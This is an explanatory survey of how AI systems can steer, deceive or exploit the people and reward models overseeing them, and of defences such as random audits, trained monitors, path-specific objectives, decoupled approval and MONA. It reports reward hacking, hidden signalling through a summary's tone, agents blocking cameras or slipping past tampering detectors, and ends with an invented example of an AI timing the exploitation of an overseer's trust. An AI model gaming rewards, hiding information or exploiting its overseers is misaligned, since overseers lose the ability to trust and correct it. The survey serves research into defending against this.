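A rater who approves or rejects answers has two actions, and a rater who scores them from 1 to 7 has seven. A developer could commit to a list of actions such as "release", "hold back" and "retrain". A reward model has no such list, because every setting of its weights is a different way of scoring.

Regret only compares the learner with the actions on a given list, so a short list of actions isn't enough. Suppose a rater picks the better of two responses, which appear in random order. Always picking the left one would be correct about half the time, as would always picking the one on the right. A rater who flips a coin therefore has almost no regret, although their labels are worthless. The guarantee becomes useful only if the list contains rules that do better than chance, such as "prefer the response whose sources check out".

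Raters also see an answer before they judge it, whereas the players in Deng and colleagues' study move at the same time. Lin and Chen cover the raters' case with a learner that receives a signal before it acts. If the learner keeps its swap regret low for each signal separately, the shaper still can't beat its Stackelberg value in the long run. This limit holds even if the shaper knows things the learner doesn't, as an AI often does about its own work. It can fail if the learner has private information, as the buyers in the previous section do.

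The number of rounds matters because regret shrinks slowly. For exponential weights, with payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives the limit

regret per round ≤ 2 · √(ln k / n)

where k is the number of actions and n the number of rounds. For a rater who makes 10,000 approve-or-reject decisions, the limit is about 0.02. If the rater sorts the answers evenly into 50 kinds and learns about each kind separately, it rises to 0.12. With four rounds, the number of times Wolf and colleagues collected new labels, it is 0.83 even for a learner with only two actions, which rules out very little. These are worst-case limits, so a learner with few rounds may still do well, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

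The theorems also assume that every round is scored by the same payoffs. A rater whose standards have slipped may look back and find nothing to regret, because answers they would once have rejected now seem acceptable. Developers can reduce this problem by writing the standard down in advance and regrading a sample of old answers against it.

### When the overseer can't see its payoff

The most damaging failure is that an overseer often never learns what its decisions were worth. Suppose an AI submits 100 items that all look good, but 60 are bad, and the overseer approves them all. Each approved item is worth +1 if good and −1 if bad, and a rejected item is worth 0.

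| | Apparent payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | −20 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Regret from approving everything | 0 | 20 |

The overseer's measured regret is zero because approving looks like the best possible choice. Its true regret is 20, and after 1,000 such items it would be 200. A no-swap-regret rule wouldn't help, since the only available swap is to reject the items, which appears to lose 100 points. Even the true regret understates the loss, because an overseer who could tell the items apart would have approved only the good ones and earned 40.

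*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) calls games like this "hopeless". It studies partial monitoring, where a learner has to infer its losses from indirect feedback. When two actions always produce the same feedback, an adversary can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever rule the learner uses. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), every hopeless game contains actions that could each be best but that the learner can't tell apart. The same paper describes the full classification of games with continuous actions, the kind a reward model plays, as an open question.

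### Partial observation in RLHF

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the same problem in RLHF. Their rater sees only part of what the AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the AI by its expected value under that belief. If s is what the AI did and O(s) is what the rater sees, the value that RLHF learns is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here G is the true value, B is the probability the rater assigns to each possible history s′, and the sum runs over all these histories. RLHF trains the AI to maximise G_obs, which measures how good its behaviour looks. In the 100-item example, each bad item has a true value of −1 and an apparent value of +1, so the rater overestimates the batch by 120 points.

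Lang and colleagues compared the policy that looks best to a rater with the policy that is best. They proved that, if neither policy is optimal by the other's measure, the one that looks best must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better partly because it makes the rater overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation.

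Their two examples involve an AI that installs software while a rater reads the log. In the first, the AI can hide the error message from a failed installation. A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried, and a trusting rater rewards the AI for hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the AI turns on long logs, which the rater dislikes. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the AI learns to produce the long logs anyway. Making the rater more suspicious therefore fixes the first problem but can cause the second.

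A developer who knew what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them, while the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine what the rater wanted.

This ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks both cases are equally likely. The developer can then learn only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. If the average is 1, the true values could be 1 and 1, or −9 for an ordinary success and 11 for one with suppressed errors. A developer who inferred the second pair would train the AI to suppress errors.

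Lang and colleagues' rater has fixed values and no memory, so the AI isn't influencing how anyone learns. The result still matters for raters who do learn, because they can't learn to correct a mistake that never shows up in what they see.

### Making the payoff visible

Overseers can escape a hopeless game by accepting a loss in exchange for information. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a spam filter that labels each email "spam" or "not spam" but never receives feedback on whether it was right. They add a third option, "don't know", which reveals the correct label but incurs a loss of c. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1. If c is above zero and no more than 1/2, the filter can hold its total regret to roughly √n after n emails. If c is higher, it can hold its regret to roughly n to the power 2/3. Over 10,000 emails, ignoring constants, that is about 0.01 per email in the first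 case and 0.05 in the second. But their adversary chooses all the emails in advance, so the result doesn't directly cover an AI that changes its behaviour in response to checks.

Lin and Chen's framework allows a learner to use unbiased estimates of its payoff instead of the payoff itself, and random audits are the natural way for an overseer to get them. An overseer could check 10 of the 100 items at random and multiply the resulting score by 10. On average, the sample would contain four good items and six bad ones, giving the correct total of −20. The estimate from one batch isn't reliable, since about 15% of samples would contain more good items than bad, but the errors average out over many batches. The estimates are unbiased only if the audit judges items correctly and the AI can't tell which ones the overseer will check.

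Another option is to have a second AI read everything the first one did. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor earns c for correctly exposing deception, earns nothing for a correct all-clear, and loses c for a mistake. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and turns the supported ones into penalties for the first AI. The researchers proved that both the first AI and the monitor will behave honestly in equilibrium if the verifier's score is always off by less than c/2 and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception.

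Tests of the method used small models that answered search questions and had access to a forbidden tool that gave away the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised use of the tool from under 1% to almost 100%. With the trained monitor, use fell to 0.0% for all three models, while an untrained monitor left it between 25% and 97%. A monitor smaller than the AI it supervised worked about as well.

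The link between this result and the theorem is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report verifier errors of 0.18c to 0.49c, all below the limit, but they calculated these from average error rates. The theorem requires the limit to hold in the worst case, and an AI under training has an incentive to find that case. The monitor also works only if the evidence is in the record, as it is when a model calls a forbidden tool.

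When the evidence isn't in the record, overseers can wait for it or try to correct for its absence. Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF goes wrong whenever raters are very uncertain, including about the future, and propose collecting feedback in hindsight. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the second approach, correcting for what raters believe. For example, if a rater praises a robot hand because it seems to be holding a ball, developers should credit the praise to holding the ball, even if the hand was only in front of it. Developers can fully recover the rater's values if the rater's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent these beliefs but haven't tested this.

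### What the guarantee leaves open

If audits let the overseer learn its true payoffs, a no-swap-regret rule limits the AI to its Stackelberg value, but the overseer may still do poorly. In the 100-item example, suppose the AI knows which 40 items are good, marks each item "ready" or "not ready", and earns 1 point for every approval.

| What happens | AI's approvals | Overseer's true payoff |
|---|---|---|
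| The AI marks everything ready, and the overseer can't see its payoff | 100 | −20 |
| The AI marks the 40 good items and 40 bad ones ready, and the overseer has no swap regret | 80 | 0 |
| The AI marks only the good items ready | 40 | 40 |

The middle row is the Stackelberg outcome. Approving "ready" items is worthwhile as long as at least half of them are good, so the AI includes as many bad items as it can without losing the overseer's approval. With the guarantee, the AI gets 20 fewer approvals and the overseer avoids a loss. But the overseer ends up no better off than if it had rejected everything, and half of what it approves is bad.

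An overseer with some idea of what the AI wants may do better. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers a learner that knows its own payoffs and has a list of the opponent's possible payoffs, with a probability for each. The paper shows how to compute efficiently the no-regret rule that earns this learner the most. Under this rule, the learner offers each type of opponent an acceptable long-run outcome and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from it. But this learner also has to know its own payoffs, so the method doesn't help an overseer who can't see their own.

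### Should overseers only approve or reject?

With two actions, low regret means low swap regret, so a rater who only approves or rejects could use a simpler learning rule. The same holds if the rater sorts answers into kinds, provided the rater keeps regret low for each kind separately.

This result is a fairly weak reason to restrict raters to two choices. The overseer in the 100-item example had only two actions, which didn't help because the payoff was hidden. A rater who can also call for an audit has a third action, so the result no longer applies. Developers could avoid this by choosing the audits at random themselves, leaving the rater with only two choices.

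Approve-or-reject decisions also discard information. If a rater approves any answer worth at least 6 out of 10, an answer worth 6 earns the same reward as one worth 10, and the AI has no reason to write the better one. A seven-point scale can carry almost three times as much information per judgement. Approve-or-reject makes more sense for a final decision, such as whether to release a product, than for training labels, which have to teach a reward model how good an answer is. This is especially true if the decision's consequences will become clear later.

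### Panels of judges

Collina and colleagues proved that a panel can be manipulable even when each of its members has no swap regret, so developers can't assume that several such judges will be harder to manipulate than one. In their example, a shaper and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the shaper, and the shaper earns 1 when the learners disagree. An AI might have a similar interest in disagreement if split votes go to a more lenient reviewer.

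Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights. They see the same history, so they always choose 1 with the same probability p. Because they randomise independently, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p is 1/2. The shaper keeps p close to 1/2 by alternating between 0 and 1, and earns almost 1/2 a round.

No fixed strategy does as well, not even a fair coin flip in every round. Coin flips produce imbalances, and when 1 has come up more often, both learners lean towards 1 and agree more. A shaper facing a single indifferent learner could get the reply it wants by slightly changing its fixed mix, but here any such change pushes both learners the same way and makes them agree.

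Collina and colleagues proved an advantage of only about 0.000006 points a round in a long game. Their bounds are loose, and a rough calculation for the fair coin gives around 0.015. The learners also lose almost nothing, because they match the shaper about half the time in either case. The example therefore shows that the guarantee for one learner doesn't extend to a panel, but it isn't evidence that panels lose much.

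Their remedy makes the learners choose their strategies together:

1. The learners set a target, which is the set of long-run outcomes that could arise if the shaper used fixed strategies and the learners' replies formed a Nash equilibrium among themselves.
2. They track how far actual play has drifted from this target.
3. In each round, they compute a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game in which the shaper's goal is to increase the drift.
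4. Each learner plays its own part of that equilibrium, randomising independently.
5. They observe the shaper's action and update their record of the drift.

After T rounds, play is within √(2/T) of the target, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A further modification lets the shaper reach any of these outcomes with a fixed strategy, so it gains nothing in the long run by varying its play.

The learners don't need to know what the shaper wants, but they must know one another's payoffs and all follow the same procedure. Collina and colleagues added a safeguard in case one departs from the procedure. Each learner compares its actual payoffs with those it expected and, if they differ too much, switches to a no-swap-regret rule of its own. This preserves its individual guarantee but not the joint one. The comparison requires each learner to choose at random some of the time, or 10% of the time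 in a game of 10,000 rounds.

Nash equilibria are also hard to compute in large games. Collina and colleagues proved that no efficient method can give every group of learners both low regret and joint protection, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This matters less for small panels, because two judges who each approve or reject have only four combinations of votes, while ten judges have 1,024.

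Human raters are unlikely to follow such a procedure, but a developer could program AI judges to follow it. Collina and colleagues mention a simpler solution, in which the learners share random numbers that the shaper can't see and so act as a single learner. In the matching game, both would then make the same choice every time and the shaper would earn nothing. Competing online sellers, the case they had in mind, may not trust each other enough to share random numbers or may face legal limits on sharing information, but a developer who runs all the judges has neither problem.

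For panels in general, this suggests rewarding the AI only for the final verdict, so that it gains nothing from how the votes split. If the panel also learns as a unit from how its verdicts turn out, it becomes one learner with two actions. Judges with different knowledge would still be useful for catching different faults. Several copies of the same AI judge offer much less protection, since they miss the same faults.

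### Do reward models have any such guarantee?

Developers train reward models by gradient descent, usually on a growing collection of labels. The simple rule closest to this is follow-the-leader, which always picks the action with the best record so far. Hartline shows that an opponent can make this rule earn nothing in a game where playing either action throughout would have succeeded half the time. Follow-the-leader is the best possible rule when the data come independently from a fixed source, but a policy that changes in response to the reward model isn't a fixed source.

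A reward model is as predictable as follow-the-leader because neither randomises, but the comparison isn't exact, since a reward model can give intermediate scores. Gradient descent keeps ordinary regret low when the error is convex, but a deep network's error generally isn't. Even when ordinary regret is low, manipulation is still possible.

Pooling all past labels also resembles the mean-based learning that shapers exploited in the previous section. Pooling helped in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but the policy in those experiments couldn't influence the labels.

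Gradient descent does have a proven guarantee in repeated auctions. According to Collina and colleagues' review of earlier work, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2024 that bidders can be non-manipulable if they apply gradient descent to a particular mathematical description of their bidding strategy. Two papers from 2026 extended this result to other low-regret rules. All three papers rely on the structure of auctions and on knowing that the seller wants revenue.

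The review also describes a method by Anagnostides and colleagues for learners that choose from a continuous, convex set. It limits the stronger measure, profile swap regret, to about d/√T per round, where d is the number of dimensions and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, a linear reward model with 1,000 weights would need 100 million rounds to bring this figure down to 0.1. Neither result covers a neural network that developers retrain on the outputs of the AI it scores.

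## Can an AI be trained so that steering its overseer earns nothing?

If reward models can't be guaranteed to resist manipulation, developers can instead change what the AI is rewarded for. An AI has an incentive to steer its overseer only if its actions can affect its reward by changing the overseer. Some training methods prevent this by calculating the reward as if the overseer hadn't changed. Others give an action no credit for rewards that come later.

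### Ignoring changes in people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, separate out the "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A user's political opinions are one example. Let U(a, z) be the AI's total reward when it takes action a and the delicate part is in state z. The two objectives are

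ordinary: U(a, Z(a))

path-specific: U(a, Z(ā))

Z(a) is the state that the AI's action a produces, and Z(ā) is the state that some default action ā would have produced. The AI still gets credit for the action's other effects, but the action's effect on the delicate state is not counted.

In a small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person stands on the short path beside a river.

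| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10 |
| Push | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, it takes the short path. Similarly, an AI trained this way would have no reason to lower a rater's standards, but it would still take advantage of standards that had already dropped.

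The main drawback is that developers must estimate what would have happened without the AI's influence. Beyond a single step, they can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or extra assumptions. They can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or hold that state at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time.

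### Penalising changes in people

Developers can also charge the AI for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders to maximise

E(current) + ν₁ · E(initial) + ν₂ · E(natural)

Each E is the engagement that the chosen items would produce under one of three sets of preferences: those the user has now, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set the weights, which were equal in the experiments. An item therefore scores lower if it appeals to the user only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

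| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The gains in the other two columns are less informative than they look, because the penalised recommender was trained to raise those numbers. The method worked almost as well when the recommender was trained on a model of users learned from past clicks, which is a more useful finding because developers can't observe preferences directly. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them so that manipulation would increase the recommender's reward.

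The penalty also applies to good changes, such as learning to enjoy a difficult subject, unless the developer has listed them as safe. Later work hasn't found a baseline that avoids this problem. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI that can influence what people want, and found that each either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

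### Learning a goal without choosing it

An AI that learns its goal from people while acting on it has another way to cheat, because it can steer the learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function R depends only on facts about the environment:

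P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) · P(environment | history)

The sum runs over all the environments the AI might be in. The AI's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is correct there.

The main example from Armstrong and colleagues is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child whose goal is banking gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, while a child whose goal is medicine gets 1 for becoming a doctor. If the parents always agree, the child learns the goal by asking but can't influence it. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

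Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that gives a total of 9, while asking the father gives only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better for either a future banker or a future doctor, since it avoids the penalty.

A weaker condition, called unriggability, requires that the AI can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn. Even when this condition holds, the AI can still have a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess. By default, the AI will want its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI has a reason to make the switch, because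 losing at chess is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that developers can make any such process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. The AI pursues the goal that someone would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched it on, rather than the goal they actually write. They tested this in a small gridworld where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent avoided asking, so its goal stayed undecided, and it went for the banker's money. It credited itself with 4.9 points but earned −0.1 by the parents' standard. The counterfactual agent went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

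Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide in advance how the AI should interpret every kind of evidence, and they lose much of their freedom to correct it later.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave the overseer free to give feedback as the AI acts. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, called a, and asks the overseer about the other, called k. Training uses only the answer about k:

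θ ← θ + α · d · ∇θ log π(k | s)

Here π(k | s) is the policy's probability of choosing k in situation s, α is the step size, and d is the feedback, which action a may have corrupted. The overseer's approval already takes an action's long-term consequences into account, so training doesn't credit the action for later feedback.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that working deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next feedback. The agent currently works half the time and presses the button the other half.

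| The agent asks about | Average feedback on working | Average feedback on pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action it performs | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the button raises both averages by 5, so working keeps its lead and training favours it.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback the agent received, so the agent could tamper with that feedback by moving the blocks.

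| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent got past the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from switching to short-sighted training on approval, and decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained. But the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so these results assume an unusually good overseer.

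The proof also assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every action equally, which persuasion often doesn't do. A flattering answer may make a rater more tolerant of flattery, so that they rate other flattering answers higher when asked about them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such "self-aggrandizing" actions break the assumption. Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because they must judge actions whose results nobody will see.

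### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to language models with weaker assumptions. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The AI takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The overseer predicts how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.
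3. Training rewards the step for its immediate result and for the overseer's approval, and ignores all later rewards.
4. The AI takes the next step, which training treats separately.

If r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the AI chooses its action to maximise

ordinary training: r(now) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(now) + A(now)

An AI trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such an AI has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it still has one to influence the approval it is about to receive. MONA therefore targets shaping but does nothing about flattery that works immediately.

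They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that must pass them | Wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed | Scored lower on its own tests but better on hidden ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary's tone | Got about the best score possible without using nationality |
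| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and had only two steps. In the loan data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances differently depending on nationality. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English applicant as having "very little disposable income".

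This result is good evidence that a model can learn to pass hidden information to its later self, but weaker evidence that monitoring teaches it to hide things. The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still concealed it. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. In another environment, two AIs trained the ordinary way to bid in auctions never settled into the collusion that the researchers expected, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

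Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced the contrast in the box-pushing environment and then tested approval that a model had to learn, whereas the original experiment had calculated it from a policy that already behaved well. With learned approval, Heath saw no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval. Most of the time it did neither, so the absence of hacking is not much of a success. The overseer's foresight may be the hardest part of MONA to supply, although a toy gridworld can't show how well a language model would learn it.

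MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and fix most cheating. That advice now looks dated for AIs that work on long tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks, though the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

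### Why approval shouldn't wait for results

Seeing where a step leads may help an overseer judge it, but basing approval on the outcome can bring back the incentive to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a frozen copy of the model make the final decision, then using the result as the approval for the summary. The hidden signalling returned because the model being trained, although not trained on its own later reward, could still gain approval by writing summaries that swayed the frozen copy.

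They describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and judges whether the step would help. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and uses that as the approval, which amounts to ordinary training. Delegating the forecast to someone smarter is also risky. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so reward the trick without anyone mentioning it.

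This addresses a different failure from hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues proposed for raters who can't foresee an answer's consequences, although the two seem to conflict. Hindsight feedback exposes answers that sound good but turn out badly, provided that the AI can't tamper with the evidence in the meantime. If it can, as with the blocked camera, hindsight feedback rewards the tampering. Random audits are safer if the auditor examines something the AI can't reach, or if developers use the findings to train better overseers rather than to reward the audited step. Training overseers on the findings still carries some risk, because an overseer who learns from doctored results will approve of the wrong things, but the AI gets no reward for doctoring them.

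### When to remove credit and when to restore it

MONA withholds credit for an action's effect on later rewards, while Gauthier and colleagues' foresighted policy optimization (FPO) adds credit for an answer's effect on the reward model. Both are meant to prevent reward hacking, but they suit different conditions.

| Situation | Can the AI sway the labels? | Does the reward model retrain on the AI's outputs? | Credit for influencing the reward model |
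|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests grade the AI's programs | Hardly | Yes | Restore it |
| One user rates an assistant daily for months | Yes | Yes | Remove it |
| Developers keep an old reward model | No new labels | No | None to remove or restore |

As the earlier FPO examples showed, foresight discourages the AI from giving overrated answers when the labels are sound, but rewards it for misleading the rater when they aren't. If developers keep an old reward model, the AI has no future updates to influence, but MONA can still help if the AI can tamper with something else, such as the records that the reward model scores.

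FPO and MONA conflict less than they seem to, because they have a similar form. In FPO, the developer uses a formula to estimate how an answer will change the reward model and adds the result to that answer's immediate reward, much as a MONA overseer adds approval. The AI doesn't have to plan across several rounds of retraining. In M-FOS, by contrast, the shaper discovers by trial and error which actions change the other learner to its own advantage, and it can find ways of doing this that nobody else foresaw. Foresight is therefore safest when it comes from someone who can explain why the predicted effect is good, and a formula meets that standard only if its labels are sound.

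In many real cases, an answer affects both the reward model and the rater. A path-specific objective could in principle keep credit for effects on the reward model and remove credit for effects on the rater. In the earlier FPO example, a fooled rater's label of 8 gave a flawed answer an effective reward of 7. Suppose that rater was a user whom the AI had flattered for a month. If the developer instead uses the label of a new rater, who has never met this AI and gives the answer a 4, the effective reward falls to 5. The new rater's label stands in for the one the user would have given without the flattery. This combination is untested, and it wouldn't help with an answer that fools every new rater at first sight.

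### Influence without an incentive

An AI can change its overseer even when it gains nothing by doing so. In the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues found that preferences drifted even when the recommender chose topics completely at random, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift by showing people the same topics more often. The researchers call a delicate state "stable" if behaviour that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to do harm, and path-specific training is safe only when the state is stable. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also point out that the content a user finds most interesting could happen to radicalise them, in which case a recommender would radicalise its users by accurately recommending what interests them, even with no incentive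 to change their politics.

Short-sighted training doesn't prevent such side effects either. The one-step recommender tested by Carroll and colleagues pushed users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. An AI trained with MONA may take the first step of a hack because that step earns approval for some other reason, and then be able to exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than deliberate planning, but because it can happen, they couldn't prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks.

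Selection among models can bring the incentive back, as it did when Krueger and colleagues copied their most successful agents. The path-specific recommender experiment corrected for this by selecting which systems to copy using scores calculated as if users' preferences hadn't changed. A developer choosing between versions of an assistant could similarly ask people who have used none of them to rate each version's answers. A version that had made its regular users easier to please would then gain no advantage from it, although those users would still have changed.

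## Can an overseer steer back, or hide how it learns?

Changing an AI's reward removes much but not all of its incentive to steer an overseer. Research on games suggests two further defences. An overseer could shape the AI in return, or it could hide what it wants and how it learns, so that the AI can't work out how to steer it.

### When two shapers meet

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied shapers of equal ability, using the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Weis and colleagues. Like the shaper in ShapeLLM, their "learning-aware" agents updated only after a long run of episodes and were rewarded for the whole run, while naive agents updated after every episode.

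| Who trains together | What the learning-aware agents learn |
|---|---|
| One learning-aware agent and naive learners | To extort the naive learners, even if it starts by always defecting |
| Two learning-aware agents that have already learned extortion | To cooperate with each other |
| A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents | To cooperate with each other |
| Learning-aware agents only | To defect |

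These results depend on whether an agent can watch its partner learn. A naive partner changes many times during a run, so the agent discovers that rewarding cooperation produces more of it. The agent therefore moves away from defection and towards extortion. A learning-aware partner keeps the same parameters throughout the run, so there is no learning to exploit, and the best reply to its extortion is to cooperate. Two extortioners therefore push each other towards cooperation. In a group without naive learners, no agent sees another learn, so agents that defect never discover that reciprocity would increase their reward.

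The pattern also held for neural networks that had to infer from play what kind of partner they faced. But when Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with M-FOS's update rule instead, the whole group defected.

The mixed group is only partly encouraging for an overseer who hopes to steer back, because the networks cooperated with each other but kept extorting the naive learners. An AI might likewise deal fairly with a developer who watches how it learns, while exploiting raters who don't. Extortion isn't always the result, though. In a game where apples grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river, the learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

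### Does equal ability lead to a truce?

There is an argument that shapers of similar ability will settle into a stable truce. It is based on Foerster and colleagues' finding that a LOLA agent designed to anticipate another LOLA agent's steering did no better than an ordinary LOLA agent. If extra anticipation helps so little, both sides should soon stop trying to outthink each other. Trying to dominate an equal would then do a shaper more harm than good, and the main danger would be that one side attacks because it wrongly believes the other is weaker.

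M-FOS's exploitation of LOLA doesn't refute this, because M-FOS looks much further ahead. It does show that two shapers can be far from equal. Chicken is a more direct counterexample, because the two LOLA agents that kept crashing there were identical. Letcher and colleagues also proved that in their tandem game, LOLA can only settle where both riders are worse off, whatever the step size.

Looking further ahead can even make cooperation break down. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the other player's updates a LOLA agent anticipated in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but earned little when they looked many updates ahead. This was because each far-sighted agent was trying to extort the other, not because they had simply given up on cooperation. One of them, with its policy frozen, extorted a new naive learner. An agent that looks far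 ahead plans for a partner that has already yielded, but its real partner is also an extortioner and won't yield. A shorter look-ahead keeps the imagined partner closer to the real one. Adding a naive gradient to the update also improved the results.

An agent can win at Chicken without being the better modeller. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), a LOLA agent that assumed its opponent had a high learning rate took advantage of one that assumed a lower rate. The first mostly drove straight, while the second almost always swerved. Assuming a higher rate makes an agent push harder, which works only if the other side gives way.

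The truce is therefore plausible in some games, but equal ability doesn't guarantee it.

### When the AI has the better model

An AI may also understand its overseer better than the overseer understands the AI. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a leader that knows its follower's payoffs and learning statistics. The follower sees only the payoff of the action it takes, much as an overseer who rejects a proposal may never learn how it would have turned out. The follower uses the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each action by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried actions, then picks the action with the highest score.

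In the "honeypot" phase, the leader plays so that one target action gives the follower a high payoff. In the "trap" phase, it switches to a strategy that makes some other action better for the follower. As long as the follower keeps choosing the target action, the leader gets more than its Stackelberg value.

An invented example shows how long this might last. Suppose approving an AI's work without checks gives an overseer a reward of 0.9 per round for 100 rounds, while checking has averaged 0.5. The reward for approval then drops to 0.2. If we ignore the bonus for rarely tried actions, approval keeps the higher average for another 133 rounds. An AI that could track those averages would know when to stop exploiting the overseer and rebuild trust.

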